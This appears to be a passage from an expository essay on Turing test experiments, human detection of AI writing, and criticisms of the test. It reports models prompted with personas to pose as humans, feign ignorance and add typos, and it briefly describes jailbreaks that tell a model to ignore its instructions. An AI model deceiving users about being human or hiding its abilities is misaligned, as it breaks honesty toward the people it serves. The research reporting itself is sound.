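In controlled Turing tests, judges have mistaken ELIZA for a human in about one game in five. Three large language models have done at least as well as real people, but reliably only with a persona prompt, an instruction telling them what kind of person to imitate.

Most of this evidence comes from Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists who began the work at the University of California San Diego. They used ELIZA as a control in *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?* (2023) and in their later experiments. If judges could not tell a 1960s keyword program from a person, they were probably guessing or not paying attention, and their verdicts on newer systems would mean little.

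### The two-party tests of 2023 and 2024

According to *Who are you?* (2026), more than 1.5 million players of an earlier online game chatted for two minutes with either a human or a language model, and those who got a language model recognized it only 60% of the time. Jones and Bergen objected that without a weaker program for comparison, it was hard to tell whether the models were convincing or the players careless.

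In their first study, volunteers recruited through social media each questioned a single witness for up to five minutes. ELIZA was a modern copy that runs the DOCTOR script. In an early version of the paper, it had convinced judges that it was human in 27% of 60 games, and the figure fell to 22% with more games. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored between 6% and 50% depending on its prompt, the instructions for how it should behave. ELIZA did better than several versions of GPT-4 and every version of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Judges accepted the human witnesses as human in 66% of games, but that figure may be too low because some volunteers pretended to be machines for fun.

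In the second study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) paid 500 people to play one game each, assigned roles at random, and registered their hypotheses in advance. ELIZA again convinced 22% of its judges, while GPT-3.5 convinced 50%, GPT-4 54% and the human witnesses 67%. GPT-4's figure was statistically indistinguishable from 50%, but judges accepted real people significantly more often than GPT-4.

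A 50% score is hard to interpret when each judge questions only one witness. Such a judge can call every witness human, or none, so a machine's score depends partly on how trusting the judges are. In a three-party test, the judge has to choose between a machine and a person and can compare their answers directly, which should make the test harder for the machine.

### The three-party test

Jones and Bergen posted the first results of their three-party test in March 2025, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Their full account, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, appeared in *PNAS* in May 2026 and added a longer experiment.

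The researchers first recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at their own university, then repeated the study with 158 paid participants from the website Prolific. Each person played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as a human witness. The judge saw two conversations side by side on a screen that looked like a messaging app, and sent the first message in each. The two sides took turns sending messages of up to 300 characters. The program delayed the machines' replies according to their length, so that speed would not give them away. After five minutes at most, the judge had to pick the human, state how confident they were and give a reason. Judges were not told whether they were right.

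The machines were ELIZA, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and Llama with two prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. They also gave it the rules, a description of the screen, recent news, and facts the other players would know, such as how much the study paid. The persona prompt included the same kind of background information, plus an instruction to answer as a fairly introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o received only the plain prompt.

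Each judge was to meet four machines in random order: GPT-4.5 with the persona, Llama with the persona, one of those two models without it, and either ELIZA or GPT-4o. The 1,023 games left after exclusions had a median of eight messages. The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picked it as the human.

| Machine | Students | Online participants | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
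| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 185 of 254 (72.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 139 of 247 (56.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 47 of 123 (38.2%) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 50 of 141 (35.5%) |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 31 of 133 (23.3%) |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 27 of 125 (21.6%) |

When GPT-4.5 had the persona prompt, judges comparing it with a real person picked it as the human almost three times out of four. Every machine fooled the students less often than it fooled the online participants. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students may have had more in common with their human witnesses, whom they could ask about slang or places to have lunch on campus. Most students still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student.

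### ELIZA against the 50% and 30% marks

ELIZA's win rate was 23%, far below the 50% expected if judges could not tell it from a person. The shortfall was statistically significant in both groups (p < 0.001).

Jones and Bergen use this result to answer a serious objection to the 50% mark, that a machine could reach it merely because the judges made no effort and guessed at random. Judges who guessed would have picked ELIZA half the time too. The actual judges rejected it in more than three quarters of games, so they were trying to tell machines from people and could do so for some machines.

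This reply counters the charge that the judges were guessing, but it doesn't show that they could have noticed subtler differences, because ELIZA is easy to catch. Jones and Bergen conceded in their 2024 paper that a critic could always ask for a more demanding control. The objection hardly matters for GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, because judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

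Another difficulty is that results based on few games are less likely to be statistically significant. The researchers counted a model as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50% while ELIZA's was. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of 76 games (42%) against the online participants, which was not significantly below chance. The result is compatible with an underlying rate from about 32% to 53%. With the students as judges, this version of the model clearly failed.

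The 30% mark, which the University of Reading took from Turing's forecast, is much easier to reach. ELIZA also missed it, but not by much. It won 31 of 133 games, which is compatible with an underlying rate between about 17% and 31%. Among the online participants it won 20 of 73 games, and two more wins would have put it just above 30%. GPT-4.5 without a persona exceeded 30% overall, so it would pass under the university's rule, although judges correctly picked the human in almost two thirds of its games.

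### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Because five minutes is a short time to question two witnesses at once, Jones and Bergen ran the experiment again with a fifteen-minute limit, and this time judges could not end a game early. The 205 participants, all from Prolific, played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it with the same persona prompt.

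GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), Llama 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA 16 of 95 (17%). The judges were therefore no better than chance at telling either language model from a person, even in games three times as long. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only just significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

ELIZA's win rate was lower than the 27% it had achieved in five-minute games with online participants. This is to be expected of a program that runs out of suitable replies, but there were so few games that the drop could be due to chance. GPT-5 also did worse than GPT-4.5 had with online participants, but the reason is unclear because both the model and the time limit had changed. Llama's results are a better guide to the effect of time because it used the same persona prompt in both experiments. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, which could also be due to chance.

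These results are for typed conversation. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that converse by speech, and human judges classified 73% of the dialogues correctly, so success in text does not guarantee success in speech.

### Two comparisons

ELIZA's 23% win rate is, by itself, weak evidence about what the test measures. If slightly under half the judges had picked a witness at random and the rest had recognized ELIZA every time, it would have won about 23% of its games without seeming human to anyone. Some mistakes are also expected in any imperfect test. Two comparisons from the table are more informative.

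ELIZA won 31 of 133 games and GPT-4o won 27 of 125, a difference of less than two percentage points in ELIZA's favour. This difference could easily be due to chance, and either system's true win rate might be about ten points higher than the other's. But GPT-4o is far more competent. It can name the capital of France, summarize a story or write a working computer program, none of which ELIZA can do. If win rates rose steadily with competence, GPT-4o would have won far more often than ELIZA.

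The judges may have rejected the two systems for different reasons, so the rejections don't show that the systems are equally capable. A low win rate means that judges usually didn't think the machine was human, but it leaves open whether the machine was incompetent or merely recognizable as a machine.

A defender of the Turing test can accept all this, because neither ELIZA nor GPT-4o passed. The defender may claim only that a machine must understand in order to pass, which leaves open whether a machine that fails might also understand. The other comparison is more relevant to passing.

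With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 185 of 254 games (73%). Without it, the same model won 50 of 141 (35.5%). The judges came from the same two groups, and both prompts told the model that it was in a Turing test and gave it the same kind of background information. The main difference was that the persona prompt described a character, an introverted young person who uses slang. That description did not retrain the model or teach it to reason.

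The win rate would still be a poor measure of understanding if the instructions only brought out an ability that GPT-4.5 already had, which is plausible. A student who knows the subject may fail an exam by writing ten pages when the examiners wanted one, then pass once somebody explains the format. GPT-4.5 may likewise have been able to seem human but lacked information about what judges would look for. In that case, telling the model how to present itself made a difference of 37 percentage points, and anyone who saw only the two scores would think they belonged to very different systems.

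GPT-4o is far more competent than ELIZA, but their win rates were nearly the same. The win rate doubled between the two versions of GPT-4.5, even though they used the same underlying model. ELIZA's score alone shows at most that a program without understanding sometimes wins. Together, the comparisons suggest that something other than understanding accounts for much of the difference in scores, at least in tests of this length.

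The results still suggest that competence matters. With the same persona prompt, GPT-4.5 did considerably better than Llama. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 with both of the prompts they shared, although in 2024 the two were almost level. ELIZA's results also suggest that competence matters, because it lost most of its games despite having none of a modern chatbot's polite long-windedness. When judges in the 2024 study recognized it as a machine, they mostly cited unnatural replies and a lack of awareness of the context. To do better, it would have needed to respond to what the judge had said.

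GPT-4o had no persona prompt in the three-party test, and the fifteen-minute experiment included no model without one, so nobody knows whether the persona would make as much difference in a longer conversation.

### The persona prompt

There is some evidence that GPT-4o would also have benefited from a persona prompt. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, the published version of their second study, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) reported a two-party test in which undergraduates judged GPT-4o with a persona prompt to be human 77% of the time, and the human witnesses 71% of the time. Without a persona, GPT-4o won only 17% of its games against students in the three-party test. Part of that 60-point gap must be due to the different rules, since a two-party judge can judge any number of witnesses to be human, but the rules probably don't explain all of it.

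The 2024 paper prints its persona prompt in full. The prompt told the model to type mostly in lower case, make spelling mistakes and use a word or two instead of a whole sentence. It also told the model it was bad at maths, spoke no languages beyond those on a list and didn't know very much. As Plaat's argument would predict, the prompt made GPT-4 seem human partly by making it seem less competent.

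Small changes to a prompt can matter too. The most successful prompt in the 2023 study was a light revision of an earlier one, with the model now asked to be less informal. Similar changes to other prompts did not help, and Jones and Bergen often found it hard to understand why a prompt worked.

Jones and Bergen argue that credit for passing the test belongs to the model rather than to the researchers who wrote its prompt. They point out that every AI system needs some kind of programming, and that people wrote ELIZA's rules too. A language model with no prompt would fail for a trivial reason, such as admitting that it is an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave the same way without a prompt, and this would hardly change what its success means. These are good reasons to credit the model, which had to produce the conversation itself because a prompt of a few hundred words cannot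 contain replies to everything a judge might ask.

But they also admit that the failure with the plain prompt is significant. That prompt gave the models the goal, but they apparently could not work out how to reach it. In UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen says the models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

A newer model seems to have managed this. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, told ChatGPT 5.2 that they were organizing a Turing test and asked it to suggest a prompt. The model wrote that the witness should be a Finnish student or working adult between 18 and 35 who answers briefly, hesitates, forgets details and sometimes contradicts himself. It warned against lists, textbook structure and understanding everything too quickly. The prompt's stated aim was to seem like a credible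 ordinary person, not intelligent or helpful.

The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers, and used the prompt in a three-party test in Finnish. They had expected judges to recognize the machine, partly because models have less Finnish than English to learn from. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were too uncertain to count. Guessing would produce a similar result, but the sample is small. Without the uncertain verdicts, it is compatible with judges who are right anywhere from about 35% to 68% of the time. The test also didn't include ELIZA, so it doesn't show whether these judges could have caught a weaker program. Still, the study makes it doubtful that a model needs a human to invent its character.

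### Why some judges picked ELIZA

ELIZA's 31 wins in the five-minute test came from different people, since no judge was meant to meet it more than once. The ELIZA effect does not seem to explain many of these wins. Jones and Bergen read the conversations and the judges' reasons, and found that many judges had picked ELIZA because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote that the witness was sarcastic, and another that an AI would not be so rude. Jones and Bergen allow that some judges may have been gullible or inattentive.

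Jones and Bergen had found something similar in 2023, when some judges said ELIZA was "too bad" to be a current AI model. They proposed two other explanations for its score in that study: it lacks the verbosity and eagerness to help that people recognize in language models, and it rarely says anything definite enough to be wrong.

These judges had an idea of how a modern AI behaves, saw that the witness did not fit it, and concluded that it must be a person, perhaps a bored or unfriendly one. A witness who dodges every question and keeps repeating the judge's own words can give this impression without seeming to understand anything. In the three-party test, the choice also depended on the other witness. A judge might find ELIZA strange and still pick it as the human because the real human's answers sounded even more like a chatbot's.

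The papers don't report how many of ELIZA's wins came about in this way, and people's stated reasons are not always their real ones, so some judges may still have felt understood. Even so, the stated reasons show that ELIZA's win rate is a poor measure of the ELIZA effect as usually defined, because a judge can pick ELIZA without thinking it understands anything.

They also show that ELIZA's score depends on which other machines the judges have used. Judges in 1966 had never used a polite AI, so they could not have thought ELIZA too rude to be one. ELIZA's 23% came from judges who knew chatbots like ChatGPT, so we can't tell from it how often ELIZA would have won a controlled test in its own time.

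### A test of humanlikeness

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test may be best understood as a test of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence. They suggest that a lack of intelligence was probably the main thing that would have given a machine away in 1950, which is why Turing imagined questions about chess and arithmetic. Machines have since become good at such tasks, and intelligence alone no longer makes them seem human. GPT-4o's low score fits this explanation well.

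Even "humanlikeness" is not quite exact, as the researchers recognize, because the test measures perceived humanness. Judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt as the human significantly more often than they chose the real people it played against, yet a program can't be more like a human than a human is. The researchers' explanation is that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a program can match that idea better than a real person does.

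If judges could not tell GPT-4.5 from a human, they should have picked it as the human about 50% of the time, but they did so 73% of the time. One could argue that it therefore failed the test, since the judges noticed some difference between it and the human, even though they drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen reply that the same could happen with two human witnesses. One might regularly win because of a livelier manner, and nobody would say that this person had failed to seem human. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as the model if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

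The researchers do not think that the models passed through superficial tricks alone. Slang and spelling mistakes might help a machine avoid looking like an AI, but to reach 50% in a three-party test it must also seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. ELIZA's results lend this some support, since it did not sound like a modern AI and still failed. These results do not show how much understanding the successful models needed. Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so most of the machines' wins came with little testing of their reasoning.

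## What do human judges go by, and how often are they wrong?

Judges in a live Turing test go mostly by how the witnesses write and how the conversation flows, and they seldom test a witness's reasoning. In the five-minute games run by Jones and Bergen, judges mistook the machine for the human in 479 of 1,023 games (47%). Students were wrong in 39% of their games and online participants in 53%, which is no better than chance. These totals depend on the mix of machines, since judges usually identified ELIZA but usually mistook GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt for the human. People who read finished texts often do no better than chance either, although a few who work with AI writing every day are very good at recognizing it.

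### What the user adds to the conversation

Weizenbaum explained ELIZA's effect mainly by what its users did. In his 1966 paper, he compared the program to a foreigner who has a good ear but knows little English. When someone tells him "I am very unhappy these days", he understands only "I am". To seem interested, he repeats the rest by ear and asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days. The speaker can't tell from this question that the foreigner didn't understand, and may well take it for sympathy.

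Weizenbaum wrote that speakers trust their partner to have a reason for each reply, which helps them keep feeling that someone is listening. They protect that feeling by crediting the partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning. He called all this "the speaker's contribution to the conversation", and thought that people do the same when they talk to each other.

In his 1967 paper, Weizenbaum added that people may decide their conversation partner isn't so smart after all if the explanations they invent for its puzzling replies become too elaborate or start to contradict each other. He also wrote that readers who had found ELIZA's published conversation smooth and natural had gone a long way towards confirming his claim about how much people put into a conversation.

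The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had been studying the same habit without a computer since 1946. He had people ask questions and gave them "yes" or "no" answers without telling them that the answers were random. In a version from the late 1950s, he told participants that they were exploring a new approach to psychotherapy. They used a microphone to ask a counsellor yes-or-no questions about serious personal problems, and reflected on each answer with the microphone off.

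The participants heard the random answers as advice, and often said they had known at a glance what the counsellor meant. If an answer puzzled them, they asked another question to find out what he had in mind, or waited for a later answer to clarify it. This effort typically left them more satisfied with the conversation. ELIZA at least returned some of the user's own words, while the counsellor's answers had no connection with the questions. People evidently need very little from a partner to start finding meaning in the replies.

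Garfinkel worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968 and disagreed with Weizenbaum about what its users were doing. Weizenbaum came to call it "delusional thinking", while Garfinkel thought they were using normal social skills. He argued that people in ordinary conversation have to treat each other as competent until someone proves otherwise. They take each remark as a response to the one before, and let unclear remarks pass in the hope that later ones will explain them. ELIZA's users followed these rules although the program did not, and Garfinkel thought the extra work this required made them more invested in the conversation. In a recorded discussion in March 1968, he compared ELIZA to one of two violinists, where nobody can understand what the first is doing until the second plays.

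The two men agreed that the user supplies most of the meaning. Whether the user is making a mistake depends on what she believes. A woman who finds that ELIZA's questions help her think about her father is not deluded, but she would be wrong to conclude that the program knows what a father is. Garfinkel's account explains how sensible people can find such questions helpful, and he took no position on whether ELIZA was intelligent. His best evidence is indirect, though, because the people in his yes-or-no experiments had every reason to believe their counsellor was a human who had listened to the question.

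Neither explanation does much to account for why some people read more into a machine than others do. In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed an answer in a general theory of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things that aren't human. They argued that people understand unfamiliar things by analogy with human beings, whom they know best, and that they do this more when they badly want to explain or predict a thing's behavior and when they lack company. On this theory, a lonely user should be especially inclined to see ELIZA as a person. *Statistics is not measurement* adds that people tend to notice what seems human in a machine and ignore what doesn't. A judge in a Turing test has to resist this tendency and look for what doesn't seem human.

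### What judges ask in live conversation

Few judges in the three-party test asked the kind of question Turing had imagined, and small talk was much more common. Jones and Bergen found that judges asked about opinions, emotions, humour or personal experiences in half the games. In 19% they asked whether the witness was human, and in 13% they checked whether it was aware of its situation, for example by asking about the weather or the game's screen.

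Judges were right most often when they said something strange, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes, or when they tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a language model drop its instructions, typically by ordering it to ignore everything it was told before. Joseph Weintraub had recommended gibberish for unmasking his own program after the 1991 contest. Gibberish is a sensible tactic if Weizenbaum and Garfinkel were right, because it gives the witness much less to use in a reply. But few judges tried either approach, and Jones and Bergen point out that those who did may just have been better judges.

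Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective for telling people from machines. Asking what it is like to be in love, for example, works less well than many people would expect. Language models have learned from a great deal of writing about love, and Jones and Bergen suggest that this makes the answers easy to imitate.

When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's style of writing (27%) or the way the exchange went (23%), such as a witness repeatedly avoiding questions. Many could report only a feeling. The most accurate verdicts relied on how directly a witness handled questions, or on something the witness didn't know. Ignorance was good evidence that the witness was a person, because a modern AI would have known the answer. A machine can therefore seem more human by pretending not to know things, as GPT-4 was instructed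 to do in the 2024 persona prompt.

The students asked more about logic and mathematics, while the online participants asked more about emotions and tried more often to get the witness to say something taboo. But this difference was not the main reason the students did better. They were more accurate with every strategy except one, so they would probably have done better even if both groups had asked the same things.

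### Misleading cues in written text

Most research on how people recognize AI writing uses finished texts. Readers can't ask a follow-up question or type nonsense, so these studies are better evidence of which cues people notice than of how well they would judge a Turing test.

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) ran the largest set of experiments, reported in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. They showed 4,600 people a total of 7,600 personal profiles like those in job applications, on dating sites and on holiday hosts' pages. People had written some of the profiles, and GPT-3-generation language models had produced the rest. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly only 50 to 52% of the time.

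The participants weren't guessing at random, because they agreed with one another slightly but significantly more often than chance would explain. They shared ideas about AI writing, and many of these ideas were wrong:

| What readers noticed | What they took it for | What it really indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical or repetitive content | AI | AI |
| Grammatical problems | AI | A human |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | AI | A human |
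| "I" and "my", or mentions of family | A human | Neither |

The first row shows that the profiles contained usable evidence of whether AI wrote them. A separate group of 1,300 people judged only whether profiles were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They called 12.7% of the AI profiles repetitive, compared with 7.1% of the human ones. A rule that labelled a profile as AI if at least a third of these raters found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time. The participants who were trying to spot AI did worse than this rule because they also relied on misleading cues, which offset the useful ones.

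To exploit these misleading cues, Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict which profiles people would take for human, and used it to select AI profiles for three further experiments. Participants judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, but only 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. The models had not become any more capable. As the researchers remark, a program doesn't need to be more intelligent to mention family more often. This is strong evidence that a program can seem more human without becoming more competent, at least when people read short texts and cannot ask questions.

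Readers of other kinds of text have used some of the same cues. In *A moral Turing test*, participants relied on first-person wording when trying to tell AI moral judgments from human ones. They still did better than chance after the researchers made the AI's answers sound more human.

### Is the evidence missing, or do people miss it?

A judge may fail to tell a machine from a person because nobody could tell their answers apart, or because the judge doesn't notice or use the differences. An ordinary Turing test gives the same result in both cases, so Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, designed an experiment to separate them.

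In one study, 3,824 people each made a single judgment. They read a short story about a situation such as a lie or a misunderstanding, then two answers to a question about it, one from a person and the other from GPT-4 or the newer GPT-5. Both answers were always correct, so nobody could identify the machine by looking for reasoning errors. Some participants were asked to pick the human's answer and others the AI's.

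A statistical model that used only features of the writing, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, identified the source 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. People were much worse at using these features, especially with GPT-5. The table shows their sensitivity, where 0 means guessing and higher numbers mean better discrimination.

| Judges and texts | Asked to find the AI's answer | Asked to find the human's answer |
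|---|---|---|
| People, with GPT-4's answers | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People, with GPT-5's answers | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 as judge, with GPT-5's answers | 2.09 | 2.01 |

GPT-4's answers had been recognizable mainly because they were longer than people's. GPT-5's answers were no longer than the human ones, but they contained more punctuation and fewer typing errors. Human judges made little use of these new signs and still gave considerable weight to length. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people had learned to recognize an older generation of AI and had not updated their habits.

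A perfectly consistent judge would have the same results in both columns of the table, because anyone who knows which of two answers is the AI's also knows which is the human's. But people did clearly better when they had to find the AI. Judges in a three-party Turing test have to find the human, so the usual wording of the question may make their job harder. Zhao and colleagues tested this only with written answers, so the effect might differ in a live conversation.

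AI systems can still find signs of AI authorship in ordinary AI prose. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the leading commercial models now match software built to detect AI writing. But Zhao and colleagues did not tell GPT-5 to imitate a person in their experiment, and a model with a persona prompt might leave fewer signs. With spoken dialogues, however, nine AI models all did worse than the human judges in *Human or Machine?*. The human judges recognized 84% of the dialogues between a human and a machine, but mistook about 30% of the dialogues between two humans for something else.

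### People who can tell

The best human results come from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They hired nine people to read non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and AI models wrote the other half from the same titles. Four of the readers seldom used language models, or never used them for writing. These four identified 57% of the AI articles but also labeled about half of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing, and they were confident in their answers.

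The other five regularly used language models to write or edit. Russell and colleagues gave them no training and never told them whether they were right, but on the same 60 articles they caught 93% of the AI texts and mistook about 3% of the human ones for AI. The five then read 240 more articles, and their majority opinion was wrong about only one of the 300.

The experienced readers knew which words and phrases AI models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and recognized formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They noticed that journalists repeat "says" while AI models use synonyms. The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse was true.

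A majority vote doesn't show how badly one expert can fail. One of the five caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds. The same reader then caught only five of 30 articles by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of 30 when the researchers had prompted that model to write more like a human. According to Russell and colleagues, this reader relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. The slang and lower-case typing in the Turing tests' persona prompts take advantage of the same belief.

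Knowing the subject helps judges much less than knowing how AI writes. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies of human judges, includes one in which 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. In another, seven instructors could hardly tell AI-written questions from their students' questions. Professional running coaches often failed to tell whether an AI or a human expert had written a training plan, though that study had only six participants.

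People can also learn from being told when they are wrong, at least in some conditions. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, gave 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants who were told after each pair whether they were right became more accurate, and their confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. Those told only at the end made the most mistakes when they felt surest.

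Jakesch and colleagues had found no such benefit. Their participants were right only 51.2% of the time, even with immediate feedback. The difference may be due to the task. The Czech participants could compare two passages and read text from only one model, so they had a chance to learn its style. It isn't clear how long such learning stays useful. If people still look for the long answers typical of GPT-4 when they read GPT-5, someone who has learned to spot one model may have to learn again for the next.

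In Jones and Bergen's experiments with live conversation, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted which judges would be right, whether they had five minutes or fifteen. Frequent chatbot users may be less expert than Russell and colleagues' five readers, who worked with AI prose professionally. The judges also saw short messages from models that were often playing a character, and these probably contain fewer telltale phrases than a whole article.

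### Which conditions help a judge?

Judges probably do much better when they are warned that they may be talking to a machine, but the evidence from live conversation is anecdotal. MGonz, an insulting chatbot from 1989, fooled a stranger but not people who had heard about it. A proper experiment would have the same program talk to people who expect a machine and people who don't. In a 1966 grant application, Garfinkel proposed varying what users believed about their partner. He later made some trial runs with LYRIC, a program similar to ELIZA, but never got the funding for a full study. Every judge in the modern tests knows that a machine may be answering, so those tests can't show how much the warning helps.

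In a limited test of **time**, judges given fifteen minutes did no better than chance against GPT-5 or Llama. Jones and Bergen suggest trying an hour or more. Extra time can also tire people. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants who read news items could not reliably tell AI writing from human writing. Their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items but declined after about 30, and they increasingly called everything fake.

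**Comparison with a human** helps people judge who wrote a text. Milička and colleagues cite an earlier study that used both methods and found readers more accurate with pairs of texts than with single ones. The benefit is harder to establish in live conversation, because the two-party and three-party tests mostly used different models or prompts. ELIZA did about equally well in both, but the judges were different and were answering different questions.

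Students may have done better than online participants because they shared a background with the people they questioned. But no one was randomly assigned to question somebody like themselves, and the two groups also differed in other ways, including average age (21 for the students and 39 for the online participants). Jones and Bergen leave open whether a shared background helps.

**Incentives** made no real difference to how accurately people judged dating profiles. Jakesch and colleagues offered some readers money for correct answers, and those readers were right 51.6% of the time. One would expect this if people fail because they trust the wrong cues, since trying harder wouldn't make those cues more reliable. For live conversation, higher stakes, judges with expertise in AI or psychology, and practice rounds with feedback are still only proposals. Jones and Bergen also propose teaching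 people the tactics that went with accurate verdicts, such as jailbreaks. If judges randomly assigned to learn these tactics did better than the rest, this would show that the tactics themselves work.

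## Does ELIZA's success count against the test Turing proposed?

ELIZA's success with its users is weak evidence against the test Turing proposed. The people who took it for a human in the 1960s were not trying to tell whether it was a machine, and judges who do try usually identify it as one. Critics object more broadly that any contest in fooling people rewards tricks, and the persona prompts used to get the best recent scores look rather like tricks. How serious this objection is depends on what Turing required of the machine and of the judge, and scholars disagree about both.

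### Is it too easy to fool people?

The philosopher Keith Gunderson objected to Turing's test in *The Imitation Game* (1964), two years before Weizenbaum published his paper on ELIZA. He imagined a judge who puts a foot through an opening in a wall and has to say whether a man or a woman has stepped on it. A box with an electric eye then takes the man's place and drops a rock on the judge's toe whenever a foot appears. The judge might be wrong as often as before, but this would hardly show that rocks can imitate people.

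The example works because the judge can learn so little from a sore toe. Turing chose conversation because it can cover almost any subject. Shieber lists Gunderson among the critics who thought even conversation was too narrow a range of behaviour to show intelligence.

The box of rocks comparison better fits the 1991 Loebner contest, which limited what judges could ask. Writing about that contest, Shieber called a test based on fooling people "confoundingly simple to pass" and cited ELIZA as evidence. Yet he accepted Turing's own test for the sake of argument and blamed the contest's restrictions. The organizers suggested that judges ask only what they might ask a stranger on a plane. A judge could therefore ask whether Washington has any zoos, but not whether it is bigger than a breadbasket. The second question is much harder for a keyword program to handle, because its author is unlikely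 to have prepared a reply.

Shieber compared the contest to an imaginary prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. A man with springs on his shoes wins in the first year, and his rivals respond with bigger springs. In the real contest, Joseph Weintraub won in 1991 and again in 1992. Shieber concluded that a test easy enough for the programs of the day would reward "cheap tricks", while the full test was far beyond them. That is a good argument against easy versions of the test, but not against Turing's version.

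Hayes and Ford object to the full test too. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), they point out that psychology students learn early not to design an experiment to detect nothing. A machine passes Turing's test when the judge detects no difference between it and a person. This could mean there is no relevant difference, or that the judge didn't ask the right questions. Judges' expectations also change. Some people found ELIZA quite human when it was new, but by the time of the Loebner contest, a reply that resembled ELIZA's could immediately reveal that the judge was talking to a program.

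Hayes and Ford also argue that the test demands the wrong skills. A machine that competes with a human witness has to monitor the impression it makes, hide its inhuman talents and, if possible, make the human look mechanical. They call the result "an artificial con artist". The phrase doesn't fit ELIZA, which has no way to represent what a judge thinks of it. It fits GPT-4 with its persona prompt better. But a con artist who can stay in character under free questioning must know a good deal about what other people expect. The need for deception makes the test an odd way to look for understanding, but it doesn't follow that a machine could pass without understanding anything.

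Hayes and Ford's reading of the rules would make the test easier for ELIZA. They think Turing meant the machine to replace the man in the original game while the judge still tried to work out which witness was the woman. Like the BBN vice-president who typed to a copy of ELIZA by mistake, this judge would not suspect a machine. ELIZA would still have to seem more like a woman than a real woman who was trying to help the judge. Turing's later description of the test, in a 1952 radio discussion, fits this reading less well because he replaced the single judge with a jury that makes many judgments and sometimes faces a real man instead of a machine.

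### Did Turing rule out programs like ELIZA?

Gonçalves thinks the critics have mistaken Weizenbaum's project for Turing's. Turing asked whether a machine could learn to play the imitation game, and expected this to take about fifty years. Weizenbaum's project involved no learning. He published an article in 1962 on how to make a computer appear intelligent, and four years later he had his main result with a script he had written by hand. Gonçalves argues that a machine qualifies for Turing's test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass, and that this condition excludes programs like ELIZA.

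One of the two Turing passages that Gonçalves cites as evidence is from the 1950 paper. Turing wrote that if people prepare a machine by teaching it, "human fallibility" will probably take care of itself, "without special 'coaching'". Gonçalves infers that the machine's mistakes had to come from learning and not from trickery. But Turing was describing an advantage of teaching, and he didn't forbid coaching by saying that a taught machine could do without it.

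The other passage, from 1951, sounds more like a prohibition. Turing warned that someone could arrange a machine's experiences so that it automatically developed a structure they had planned in advance. He called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. However, he was discussing how to educate a machine, and the cheating lies in pretending that the machine has learned something its teacher in effect built in. His objection to fake learning doesn't establish that only machines that learn may play the imitation game.

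Gonçalves says the passage comes from the radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*. But *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) cites a different talk, *Intelligent Machinery: A Heretical Theory*, for Turing's remark about "education", which comes just before the warning. The two talks date from about the same time, so the discrepancy matters little to the argument.

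Other remarks by Turing are hard to reconcile with a rule of exclusion. Rapaport quotes him as wanting to allow "every kind of engineering technique" to be used in the machines. Turing also asked whether a computer with enough storage and speed could play its part if someone gave it "an appropriate programme". Hayes and Ford note that he considered a machine that pretends to be worse at arithmetic than it is, a trick designed for the game.

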